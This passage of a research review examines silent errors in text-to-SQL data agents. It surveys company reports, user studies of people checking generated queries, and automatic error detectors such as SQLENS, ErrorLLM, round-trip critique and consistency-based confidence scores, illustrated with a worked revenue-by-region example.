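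For *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026), an independent researcher, built a small agent called QueryProof around a semantic layer and tested it on 80 tasks with synthetic company data. Many tasks had no correct query because the question was ambiguous or could not be answered from the data. QueryProof uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer. For instance, "gross revenue" matches one metric, so it can proceed, but "revenue" matches two, so it has to ask.

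QueryProof returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, but the other 13 were to questions it should have declined or asked about. So 35% of its answers were false successes, compared with 75% for a larger model without the layer or the rules. It also declined many questions it could have answered.

Lee discloses that five phrases in the agent's word list could only have come from the test questions, and that they covered all 16 ambiguous questions. Lee deleted the phrases before the test, which left QueryProof unable to recognize that ambiguity. A fuller word list might have prevented some of the 13 errors, but Lee had already seen test material while designing the agent, which may have helped it on other questions.

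Writing the definitions also takes work. In the extended version of *CoeusBI*, three analysts spent about eight hours in total writing views for one small BIRD database. Their views raised average accuracy across three models only from 75.7% to 78.1%, while views that a model wrote in under two minutes raised it to 80.4%. This suggests that a company could have a model draft its definitions, but it is not good evidence that the model's views were better, because the gaps are small and gold queries for this database contain errors. The unnamed company has a model draft its definitions, but a data expert has to approve each draft before it goes live.

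### The missing rate of silent errors

None of these companies reports a measured rate of silent errors in live use. One reason is the lack of reference queries. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users arrive without them, and that writing one for every question would take a great deal of work. Baidu came closest, with reference queries for 315 questions from its business lines, but it tested those questions separately from the live system.

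Companies can easily count the errors that people notice. OpenAI investigates results that employees flag, the unnamed company sends user feedback to its data experts, and Baidu's experts review failed queries. These methods miss wrong figures that nobody questions, so a low number of complaints could mean that an agent is accurate or that its errors are hard to see.

The same problem affects reports of harm. OpenAI and Baidu describe kinds of mistakes their agents can make, but neither describes a decision based on a wrong figure. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such decisions are rare. When a query crashes, the system logs a failure and somebody may write an incident report, but no software records a failure when the manager at the example company moves staff to the North because of a total of 250. The mistake may come to light only if another report gives 150, perhaps months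 later.

Even then, somebody has to trace the difference. At OpenAI, a user noticed that two dashboards disagreed about the growth in Plus subscribers, and the agent found five causes. Tang estimated that this would have taken a person hours or days. A company that hadn't kept the original query might be unable to tell whether the agent, the data or a person had caused the error. A company that did find the cause would have little reason to publish it, especially if it sells data agents.

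Company reports can show that people use these systems heavily and often save time, and they are a good source on the mistakes builders have had to fix. Measuring the error rate would also require sampling accepted answers and having analysts work them out again before seeing the agent's query.

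## Experiments with people who check the answers

OpenAI and Baidu both rely partly on users to catch their agents' wrong answers, and several groups of researchers have tested how well people can do this. Checking an answer takes three abilities. Suppose the agent at the example company gives the manager a North total of 250. The manager has to notice that the figure may be wrong. Then somebody has to locate the error by tracing it to the join to shipments, and somebody has to repair it by removing the join or getting the system to do so.

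People can have some of these abilities without the others. A manager who knows the region well may doubt the 250 but not know what a join is. An analyst could remove the join in seconds, but only after looking at the query. For silent errors, noticing is the most important ability, because without it nobody starts on the other two steps. Researchers have also tested it the least. Most of the experiments either supplied only faulty queries or measured only whether the final answer was right.

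### Checking a model's SQL or writing it by hand

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, hired 20 freelancers who knew SQL. They randomly assigned half to use a commercial text-to-SQL tool built on GPT-4o and half to write their own queries in Snowflake's editor. Everyone answered the same 12 BIRD questions, each with a hint naming the relevant columns. The tool displayed its SQL next to the question, and users could edit the SQL, generate another version or ask for changes in a chat.

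The tool's users were 31% faster (p = 0.03), but they answered only 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people writing by hand. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), since the data are compatible with a range from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of 2. One tool user's session timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and excluding that person raises the tool group's accuracy to 50%. The two groups produced correct answers at about the same rate, 4.6 per hour with the tool and 4.2 by hand.

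The first version of the study, from November 2025, reported the opposite result, with 75% correct using the tool and 50% by hand. Ipeirotis and Zheng later rebuilt the analysis from the raw data. They say they could not trace the earlier accuracy figures to graded submissions or a reproducible analysis.

The table shows what happened to the 120 answers in each group.

| Outcome | With the tool | By hand |
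|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, but ran and returned a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but unclear whether it failed visibly | 4 | 2 |

Of the answers that looked normal, 38% were wrong when people used the tool and 25% were wrong when they wrote the SQL by hand. People had submitted all of these answers as final, so people who write their own SQL also miss silent errors.

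One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and other people with that surname, returning 39 instead of 21. All four could see the SQL, and the mistake was in a single condition, but 39 was a plausible count for a database of books.

The grading of this question also had a problem. Six people, five of them writing by hand, followed the hint literally and left out the author Adam-Troy Castro, whom the gold query counts. Marking those six as correct would widen the gap to 47% against 68%. Ipeirotis and Zheng had also paired another question with the wrong gold query, but they corrected this before the final grading.

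The participants talked while they worked, and 11 of the recordings were clear enough to analyse. Participants who sounded satisfied often had wrong answers. When tool users said something positive during a task, their answer was wrong in 10 of 23 cases. For people writing by hand, it was wrong in 26 of 75 cases, about the same rate as when they said nothing positive. Some of these remarks may have been about an intermediate step, and only four of the recordings came from tool users.

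Confusion was a better sign of error. Tool users were right on 31% of the tasks where they expressed confusion and 67% of the others. But a believable total may give a reviewer no reason to feel confused.

The researchers had no record of the model's SQL before users edited it, so they couldn't measure what share of the model's mistakes users caught or how often users broke a correct query. Participants also received $100 regardless of accuracy, so they had less reason to double-check than an analyst whose manager will act on the result.

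### Business staff who were told to look for mistakes

Many intended users of data agents can't read SQL. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people from marketing, sales and business development with no professional experience in programming or data science. Each person reviewed eight analyses that Llama 3.1 had done of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company. Participants read a plain-language description of the methods and results but didn't see the code. The researchers had made sure that each description matched the code, so no participant saw a description that, for example, mentioned a filter the code lacked.

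These reviewers had unusually good reasons to be careful. Every task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. The three best reviewers would earn a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8, and everyone had to restate the methods in their own words before listing problems. They still did not catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten reviewers missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

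In one task, the model had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed this, though it takes no knowledge of statistics. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know how much holidays matter.

Participants found explicit mistakes more often than omissions, which is worrying for errors like the missing filter on plan. An accurate description of that query would include joining customers to orders and adding up the amounts by region. Every statement in it would be true, so the reader would have to notice that a step was missing.

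Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. Each participant saw all of the analyses as clearly separated steps, and half of the analyses also showed two alternatives to each step, such as another way to measure a model's error. On the pricing task, eight of the nine people who saw only the separated steps noticed the flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

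On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, but those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have made people think harder, though some participants found them too technical. With nine people per version, even the difference between eight and four could easily be due to chance. Separating the steps takes little effort and seems worth doing, but the case for listing alternatives is weaker.

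The study also doesn't show how often people would reject a correct analysis, because every analysis had at least one flaw. Some flaws were matters of quality, such as a hard-to-interpret error measure, so missing one is not always as serious as accepting a wrong total. Some participants also raised invalid objections. For example, one wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for training it.

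### Interfaces for finding and repairing a wrong query

Other researchers have tried to make the query itself easier to check. *DIY* (2021) describes an interface that links words in the question to parts of the query, explains the query step by step, and runs it on a small sample of the database so that a user can check the result with a quick calculation. The researchers reported benefits, but only from an exploratory study in which they observed 12 people using the interface.

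Ning and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 26 people from a university. Participants repaired wrong queries in four ways: by editing the SQL directly, with DIY, with SQLVis, which draws a diagram of the query, or with MISP, a chatbot that asks multiple-choice questions about the query. Each person had 45 minutes and completed 22 queries on average.

| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for correct repairs |
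|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

The methods showed no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.82) and no clear overall difference in time, though direct editing was the fastest on easy queries.

Participants' comments suggest why DIY did not help more. Most said it was useful for identifying errors, but half said it was not useful for repairing them. Its menus let users replace one table, column or value with another, but users had to edit the SQL themselves to add a missing clause. The chatbot sometimes repaired one part of a query and broke another. For example, one participant asked it to change a column in the SELECT clause, and it changed the join as well.

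Every query in this experiment was wrong, so it could not measure whether people can tell wrong queries from right ones. The researchers also excluded queries that a participant skipped without changing, which made up less than 10% of the data. In some of those cases, the participant may not have noticed the error.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) presents STEPS, a system that helps users repair wrong queries. It explains the query as a list of steps, and users correct the query by rewriting a step in ordinary language. The researchers report that STEPS beat three earlier interactive approaches on every measure they used. They also simulated a user who always found the wrong step and described the correction accurately. This simulation shows how well the software can carry out a correction, but not how well people can notice and locate the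 error.

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) built on STEPS. Users can click on a step to see the rows it produces, or point at a column name in the explanation to highlight that column in the database. For the revenue question at the example company, a user who clicked on the join to shipments would see order o1 twice. The explanation comes from fixed grammar rules applied to the SQL, so it cannot list a filter that the query doesn't contain.

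A study with 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL, compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP. All three systems used the same model, and their first query was right about half the time. People had ten minutes with each system to work on eight questions from the Spider benchmark.

| System | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct | Correct answers, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
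| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 5.6 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 3.5 |
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 1.6 |

The published accuracy figures, in the third column, leave out tasks that people skipped or never reached. The last column, calculated from the results for each level of SQL experience, includes them. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got almost as many correct answers as the experts (5.4 compared with 5.9).

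Someone who accepted every first query without reading it would have got about four of the eight questions right. Only SQLucid users did better. DIY and MISP users did worse because they ran out of time, so checking lost them more correct answers than it gained.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how often people corrected wrong queries. With SQLucid, about 52% of first queries were wrong, but only 15% of completed tasks ended with a wrong query. If nobody broke a correct query, users found and fixed about 70% of the errors. The same calculation gives under 40% for DIY and about 10% for MISP. These estimates are probably too high for all three systems, because people tend to skip the hardest tasks.

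### Why the interface studies disagree

Ning and colleagues found no benefit from interactive tools, while Tian and colleagues found a large one. The two studies had some authors in common and both used Spider, so differences in research team or database are unlikely to explain the different results.

One reason is that the studies made different comparisons. Ning and colleagues compared DIY and MISP with editing the SQL directly, and neither tool did better. Tian and colleagues found that SQLucid did better than DIY and MISP, but they had no group that edited SQL, so their result doesn't show how SQLucid compares with direct editing.

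The studies also used different queries. Ning and colleagues used only queries that models had got wrong, which they think is the main reason the tools did worse than in earlier tests. In the SQLucid study, about half of the first queries needed no repair, so some completed tasks were correct without help from the user. The 85% accuracy on that mixture is therefore not directly comparable with the 56% on wrong queries alone.

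SQLucid also lets people make repairs that DIY doesn't. A DIY user who sees that a filter is missing can't add it from a menu, whereas a SQLucid user can write a new step. This would most help people who don't know SQL, who made up half of the SQLucid participants. In the study by Ning and colleagues, 17 of the 26 participants knew at least the basics of SQL, and experienced users often ignored the tools.

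Ipeirotis and Zheng offer an explanation that also fits their own result. Their tool saved time by writing the first query. Ning and colleagues gave everyone a generated query from the start, so no one could save time that way. People in both studies still had to check the SQL, and neither study found an improvement in accuracy.

SQLucid's results are encouraging, but they come from tests on fairly small databases with a model that got half the questions wrong. Reading every step is easier to justify when half the answers are wrong than when one in ten is. A query of more than 180 lines, like the one at OpenAI, would also produce a much longer explanation.

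### Debugging with a 2026 model

*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with much newer models. The researchers gave 16 people, from beginners to database professionals, up to four hard queries that ran but returned wrong results. For three, participants could use ChatGPT, with GPT-5.4 for the first 13 people and GPT-5.5 for the last three. For the fourth, they had only a search engine. Participants had up to 20 minutes per query.

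One task was to find customers who had only visited petrol stations that stocked their preferred product. The faulty query returned everyone who had visited at least one such station. The resulting list would look normal but include too many customers.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Completed | 32 | 5 |
| Completed correctly | 23 | 1 |

ChatGPT clearly seems to have helped, though the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory because each person had only one task without it. Nine of the 32 repairs completed with ChatGPT still returned the wrong rows, even though the model was strong and people knew that the query contained an error.

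The models did better on their own than people did with ChatGPT. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the task description and the faulty query ten times for each task, and it produced a correct repair in 90 to 100% of the runs. People with ChatGPT succeeded in 23 of 43 attempts, or 53%. GPT-5.5 was right every time on three tasks and never on the fourth. It apparently failed there because it interpreted "consecutive months" in a way that didn't match the reference query, which looks more like the result of an ambiguous question than of poor SQL skills.

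People did worse than ChatGPT partly because they often didn't ask it to do the whole job. Only about a quarter of the prompts asked it to diagnose or repair the query. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the table structure. Some students asked only for hints because they wanted to learn, and one participant worried that the task description might bias ChatGPT's reading of the query. Others may have left information out by accident.

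In the recordings, participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the query, 1.3 minutes repairing the query and 1.3 minutes verifying the repair. In three attempts, they submitted a repair without verifying it. When a model can write the repair in seconds, reviewers spend most of their time understanding what the query does and what it should do.

Participants knew there was an error, and this is the most important fact about the experiment for understanding silent errors. Current models can often repair a query that is known to be faulty when they are also given the question. In day-to-day use, somebody or something first has to flag the query.

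### Choosing between results instead of reading queries

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) present APEL, a system that shows a person a question, a tiny database and several possible results. The person picks the right result without having to read SQL or a description of it. They designed APEL to produce gold queries, but the same procedure could help to check an agent's answer.

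APEL has Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write many queries for the question. It groups queries that behave alike, keeps up to 16 groups as candidates, and gives each a starting probability based on how often Codex wrote it. Then it generates random databases and looks for one on which the most likely candidates return different results. It removes rows from that database until at most 30 remain, while trying to keep the results different.

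Suppose the example company's manager has to choose the result of one of three candidate queries, or "none of the above". The tables are small enough that someone who knows what the question means can look at the rows, leave out the trial customer, count order o1 once and get 150 for the North, using some arithmetic but no SQL.

| Candidate | Result for North, South | Starting probability | After the manager chooses 150, 120 |
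|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on plan | 230, 120 | 50% | 13% |
| Right query | 150, 120 | 30% | 82% |
| Left join to shipments | 250, 120 | 20% | 5% |

APEL keeps the other two candidates because people make mistakes. During the experiment, it assumed that a person answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With four options, the chance of choosing the right one is 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775, and the chance of choosing any particular wrong one is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

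To update the probabilities, APEL multiplies each starting probability by the chance that the manager would choose 150 and 120 if that candidate were correct. This gives 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375 for the query without the filter, 0.3 × 0.775 = 0.2325 for the correct query and 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015 for the left join. Dividing each by their sum, 0.285, gives the last column. If no candidate is above 90%, APEL searches for another database and asks again, up to three times.

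Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students without computer science degrees who had never used SQL. The students worked on 240 Spider questions, with an average of 2.5 people per question and about eight rows per database. The researchers first corrected 61 of the gold queries to have a better standard for comparison.

Individual choices were right 72% of the time. After APEL combined the choices, its top candidate was right for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's most frequent query. People with SQL training wrote the original gold queries, which were also right 75% of the time. The people using APEL had never seen SQL, but they had help from a model and the original annotators did not.

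Zhong and colleagues also report that the choices raised accuracy from 43% to 73% on hard questions but only from 36% to 47% on the hardest ones. Some tasks required the students to do awkward sums, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Some questions were ambiguous, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two Kyles. The students also complained of boredom, and a set of 30 questions took one to two hours.

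APEL makes a wrong answer much easier to notice. A manager looking at a North total of 250 has to suspect an error unprompted, while someone using APEL sees 150, 230 and 250 next to the few rows that produced them. The person still has to know what the question means. Someone who thinks "paying customers" includes c2 would choose 230, and APEL would then favour the query without the filter.

The method also works only if the right query is among the candidates, as it was for 88% of the questions. If every candidate makes the same mistake, they all return the same wrong result, and the person can only choose "none of the above". Current agents can also repeat the same mistake across runs. In the courier-app task described earlier, 29 of 47 runs returned the same wrong figure.

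### No trial with planted errors

The experiments differ in how much of the checking they tested.

| Study | People | What they had to judge | Abilities they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 20 | their own queries, or right and wrong generated ones | all three |
| Virk and Liu | 10, then 18 | flawed analyses, with a warning | noticing and locating |
| Ning and colleagues | 26 | only wrong queries | mainly locating and repairing |
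| Tian and colleagues | 30 | right and wrong queries | all three |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 16 | queries they knew to be wrong | locating and repairing |
| Zhong and colleagues | 11 | results on tiny databases | recognizing the right result |

None of these experiments measured how often people notice a silent error in a company's real data. That would take a seeded-error trial, in which researchers mix known wrong answers with right ones without telling reviewers which are which. The share of wrong answers that reviewers flag is the catch rate, and the share of right answers they flag is the false alarm rate. Ipeirotis and Zheng call for such trials because their own data could not show whether users catch a plausible but wrong query.

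It is hard to predict whether people would do better or worse at work than in these experiments. Virk and Liu think people might find more errors in their usual setting. A sales manager who sees the regional totals every month might well doubt a North total of 250, while a freelancer would not know how many authors called Adam to expect. But the manager gets no warning that an answer is flawed and no bonus for finding the mistake.

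Better models could make wrong answers harder to notice. All of these experiments except the study by Sullivan and colleagues used models that are now far out of date, and the first query in the SQLucid study was wrong about half the time. Someone who has just seen several wrong answers has much more reason to read the next one carefully than an employee whose agent has been right 30 times in a row. No experiment here tested people after such a long run of correct answers.

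## Tests of automatic error detectors

Users of data agents rarely get a warning that an answer is wrong. A detector could warn them by automatically labeling a generated query or answer as probably right or probably wrong. Researchers can judge a detector by the same catch rate and false alarm rate as a human reviewer. They need both rates, because a detector that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. Many papers report only the catch rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged queries that are wrong, but readers can usually calculate the false alarm rate from the papers' counts.

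### Rules and database signals

The detectors that need the least computation look for signs of trouble in the query and the database. SQLENS, by Gong and colleagues, uses nine such signals. One runs each filter condition separately and flags the query if a condition matches no rows. Another flags joins between columns that the database's keys do not connect. A third flags a query if another table has the same columns as the one it used, since the model may have picked the wrong table.

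Some of these signals are almost always right when they flag a query, but they miss most wrong queries. Of the CHESS queries flagged for an empty result or a column of zeros or nulls, 98% were wrong, but this signal caught only 13% of the wrong queries. The signal for unneeded tables caught only 9% and often flags harmless joins.

SQLENS adds five signals from a language model, such as whether the query contradicts the notes that come with the question. It estimates how reliable each signal is from how the signals agree with one another, which requires no gold queries. The researchers compared it with asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the queries, whether each query answered its question. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and catch rates.

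| System that wrote the queries | SQLENS: caught | SQLENS: false alarms | Model's own check: caught | Model's own check: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 76% | 26% | 43% | 10% |
| Plain prompt | 49% | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| MAC-SQL | 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| CHESS | 45% | 19% | 16% | 7% |

SQLENS did best on DIN-SQL, partly because many of that system's wrong queries returned suspicious results, which are easy to detect. For the other three systems, it missed over half of the errors. A version that learned from gold queries raised false alarms on about 4% of CHESS's correct queries but caught only 23% of the wrong ones.

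None of the 14 signals tests whether a join has repeated rows, although a program can test this easily. For the example company's query with the left join to shipments, it would run:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS orders
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
LEFT JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE c.plan = 'paying';
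```

If there are more rows than orders, the join has caused fan-out.

| Version of the query | Joined rows | Different orders | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right query | 3 | 3 | no |
| No filter on plan | 4 | 4 | no |
| Left join to shipments | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Inner join to shipments | 3 | 2 | yes |

The test also catches the accidental second entry for customer c1, because the join then produces five rows for three orders. The program would have to compare the number of orders before and after the join to detect that the inner join has also dropped order o4. The test does not catch the missing filter, because every order still appears once.

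The program needs to identify which table the summed column comes from and what that table's key is. There are also some queries it shouldn't flag. Repeated rows don't affect the largest order, for example, and a query that adds up parcel weights is supposed to have one row per parcel.

### Direct critique and trained detectors

Rules cannot check whether a query fits the question. In direct critique, a language model reads both and judges whether they match. Liu and colleagues tested six models this way on NL2SQL-BUGs, their collection of right and wrong queries. Five of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 82 to 87% of the wrong queries but also flagged 31 to 39% of the right ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 67% of the wrong queries and flagged 14% of the right ones.

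The models were worse at naming the error. When a query omitted a condition that the question stated, they correctly identified the omission in 36 to 71% of cases, compared with at most 14% when the question only implied the condition. None identified a wrong join type, such as an inner join that should be a left join, though they may still have flagged some of those queries for another reason.

Researchers have also trained models to detect errors. ErrorLLM, by Hong and colleagues, first applies fixed rules, then passes the question, the tables and the query to a 7-billion-parameter model. The model outputs either one or more of 12 error labels or a "no error" label. Its training examples include real mistakes and correct queries that the researchers deliberately damaged, for instance by removing a table.

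On GPT-4o's queries for BIRD, ErrorLLM caught 516 of 677 wrong queries (76%) and flagged about 128 of 857 correct ones (15%). The fixed rules alone raised no false alarms but caught only 6.5% of the errors. Prompting a model to check the same queries caught 29% of the errors and flagged about 25% of the correct queries, which is barely better than flagging queries at random.

ErrorLLM was trained on BIRD's training questions, so its results may depend partly on patterns in how BIRD's annotators write queries. Those patterns would help less on a company's data. BIRD's faulty gold queries also distort both rates.

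False alarms matter more if software acts on them. When GPT-4o repaired the queries that ErrorLLM had flagged, it fixed 54% of the 516 wrong ones, or about 278. But the total number of correct queries rose by only about 159. If both figures come from the same run, the repairs broke about 119 correct queries, nearly all of those that ErrorLLM had flagged by mistake.

*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents HeroSQL, a trained detector. HeroSQL converts a query into a plan of operations, such as filtering, joining and adding up, with a diagram of the SQL syntax inside each step. A neural network combines these into one representation and compares it with the question. The researchers report how well HeroSQL ranks queries, measured by AUROC, but not how many wrong queries it catches at a particular cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates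 a random wrong query as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%. HeroSQL scored 62 to 63% on BIRD, which is weak, and 67 to 69% on Spider. It beat the other small models in the test.

### Google's round-trip and invented-data checks

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tested two more elaborate checks at Google, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for every step.

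In round-trip critique, the model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original question. A separate call then rates how well the two questions match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the check rejects anything below 4. At the example company, the model would translate the query without the filter as "What is our revenue by region?", and the missing words "from paying customers" would reveal the error. The model might well translate the query with the left join to shipments into the manager's own question, because the wording gives no hint that an order counts twice.

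Synthetic execution judges a query by its output. The model generates a tiny database and works out the correct answer to the question from it, or generates an answer first and then data to fit. The software runs the query on this data and rejects it if the result differs from that answer. Suppose that in the generated data, North has a paying customer with an order for 40 and a trial customer with an order for 10. The answer should be 40, but the query without the filter returns 50. The test would catch the faulty join to shipments only if the data happened to include an order with two parcels, which the researchers acknowledge their method doesn't guarantee.

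Researchers tested the checks on gold queries and on the output of a strong text-to-SQL system for questions from the BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA benchmarks.

| Check | Wrong queries caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 23% | 6% |
| Round-trip critique | 34% | 16% |
| Synthetic execution | 41% | 17% |
| Round-trip and synthetic execution | 60% | 31% |
| All three | 64% | 33% |

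In the last two rows, a query has to pass every check, so the setup behind the paper's headline figure of 64% also rejected one correct query in three. The checks are also slow. Direct critique took about 8 seconds per query, while the round trip and synthetic execution together took over 90 seconds.

Many of the apparent false alarms were correct. Synthetic execution had rejected 1,067 gold queries, and the researchers examined 90 of them by hand. They judged 63 (70%) to be faulty, including some with ambiguous questions. This result seems to be the basis for the paper's statement that over two-thirds of "generator failures" stem from flawed labels, but it doesn't support that statement, because the 90 were drawn from gold queries the detector had rejected, not from the generator's failures. The 90 also came from groups of different sizes, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate of faulty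 gold queries to 674 of 1,067, or 63%.

The sample is more useful for correcting the detector's own rates. The researchers estimate that synthetic execution really has a false alarm rate of about 4% (99% confidence interval 2 to 9%) and catches about 59% of errors (50 to 68%). That would make it a much better detector than the table suggests, though the estimates are based on 90 judgements by people checking their own tool.

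### What abstention costs

A system can use a detector to abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. Alrashed and colleagues measured the effect with the uncorrected benchmark labels. Out of 1,000 questions, their generator would answer 730 correctly and 270 wrongly. If each answer had to pass all three checks, the system would give 592 answers, 492 right and 100 wrong. The error rate among the answers people see would fall from 27% to 17%.

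To achieve this, the system would withhold 170 wrong answers and 238 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good (238 divided by 170). This is easily true for a figure used to decide where staff go, but perhaps not for the answer to a casual question that the manager will check anyway.

### Relations that must hold between queries

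A tester can sometimes show that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. *MT-Teql* (2020) gives the example of a program that calculates sines, which must be wrong if its results for sin(x) and sin(π − x) differ. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *MT-Teql* used it to test whether text-to-SQL models respond consistently when the wording of a question or the layout of a database changes but the meaning does not.

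*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers two detectors of this type, SQLHD and MRSQLGen. MRSQLGen rewrites the question and compares the results of the original and new queries. SQLHD transforms the SQL side instead. For the revenue question, a rewrite might ask for revenue by region "leaving out customers on a trial". If the North total changes from 230 to 150, at least one of the queries is wrong.

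The number of rows that meet a condition plus the number that do not must exactly equal the total number of rows. The example company has four orders, three from paying customers and one from a customer who is not paying. If a service ignores the condition on plan, it returns 4 for both counts, and their sum is 8 instead of 4.

Missing values complicate this in SQL. Suppose a new customer, c4, places one order but has no plan on record. Comparing the missing plan with 'paying' gives a result that is neither true nor false, and negating that result doesn't change it. The order therefore appears in neither count.

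| Count of orders | Original data | Service ignores the condition | With c4's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan = 'paying' | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| NOT (plan = 'paying') | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| No condition | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In the last column, all three queries return correct results, but the check raises an alarm. Adding a third count, for rows where plan IS NULL, makes the counts match the total (3 + 1 + 1 = 5).

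*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a system that uses the two-way relation to protect agents that get counts from outside services, such as the people-finding service that ignored a badly written company size. After each count, SilentGuard sends the extra requests itself. If the numbers don't add up twice in a row, it withholds the count from the agent. SilentGuard does not include the third count for missing values.

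In runs where the researchers had planted a fault, SilentGuard reduced the rate of wrong counts from 74.0% to 1.7% for seven open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% for three GPT-5.6 models. Accuracy on tasks without a fault did not fall. But the agents mostly avoided wrong answers by giving no answer. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the open models said that the count could not be determined. Against six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

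In the same study, a language model that saw the results of the extra requests flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones. When the flags were only advice, the open-model agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of cases. Telling agents they could decline to answer helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, so the researchers recommend that software, not the agent, decide whether to give an answer.

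The count relation wouldn't help much with SQL that a model has written for the company's own database, because it tests whether a service carried out a request, not whether the request fits the question. A database engine applies whatever conditions the query contains, so the counts will add up even if the query lacks the filter on plan. They also add up after fan-out. The left join to shipments produces four rows for paying customers, one for the trial customer and five in total.

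### Agreement among repeated answers

Another kind of detector asks the model the same question several times, runs all the queries it writes, and measures what share of them return the same result. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) uses that share as a confidence score. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that wrong queries tend to return many different results while correct ones return the same one.

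In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) of Numberz.ai audited a confidence score from a production system. The score combined agreement among five GPT-5.1 answers with checks for problems such as unsupported claims. On BIRD, its AUROC was only 62%, and 36% of the correct answers were withheld. Nearly all of the score's useful information came from agreement among the answers, but a single doubtful remark in the commentary could cancel that out.

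They then wrote a simpler rule and finalized it before testing it on Spider. If at least four of the five answers agree and no other check finds a problem, the system shows the answer. If only three agree, it shows the answer with a warning, and if fewer agree, it withholds it. The AUROC rose from 57% for the old score to 73%, and the share of correct answers withheld fell from 49% to 9%. The answers shown without a warning were 95.7% correct, compared with 92.6% for all answers. Agreement alone ranked the answers about as well as the full rule. GPT-5.4 judged which answers were correct, and people checked only ten of its judgements.

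Checking for agreement requires running several queries per question, which can take a lot of computing time on a large database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends it when users need high assurance, and recommends the probabilities the model assigns to its own words when extra queries would take too long. These probabilities need calibration, which means adjusting them so that, for example, 80% of answers scored 80% are right. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a study by Ramachandran and Sarawagi in which simple rescaling of these probabilities beat asking the model to check itself.

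Calibration on one set of databases may not carry over to another. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) found that when the databases or query structures differed from the training data, detectors that used model confidence caught many errors but also rejected many correct queries. A company that buys a detector calibrated on public benchmarks would also be using it on databases that differ from the calibration data.

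### Statistical guarantees

Some systems are also designed to keep the error rate below a set maximum. In a method called conformal risk control, the developer collects questions with known answers and computes a confidence score for each answer the system generates. The developer then sets a threshold at which the system would have returned wrong answers to no more than, say, 10% of these questions, with a small allowance for the sample size. The system abstains when an answer scores below the threshold. On average, the limit also holds for new questions of the same kind.

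The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of them, up to 20% of its answers can be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change, for instance when employees start asking about a new product line.

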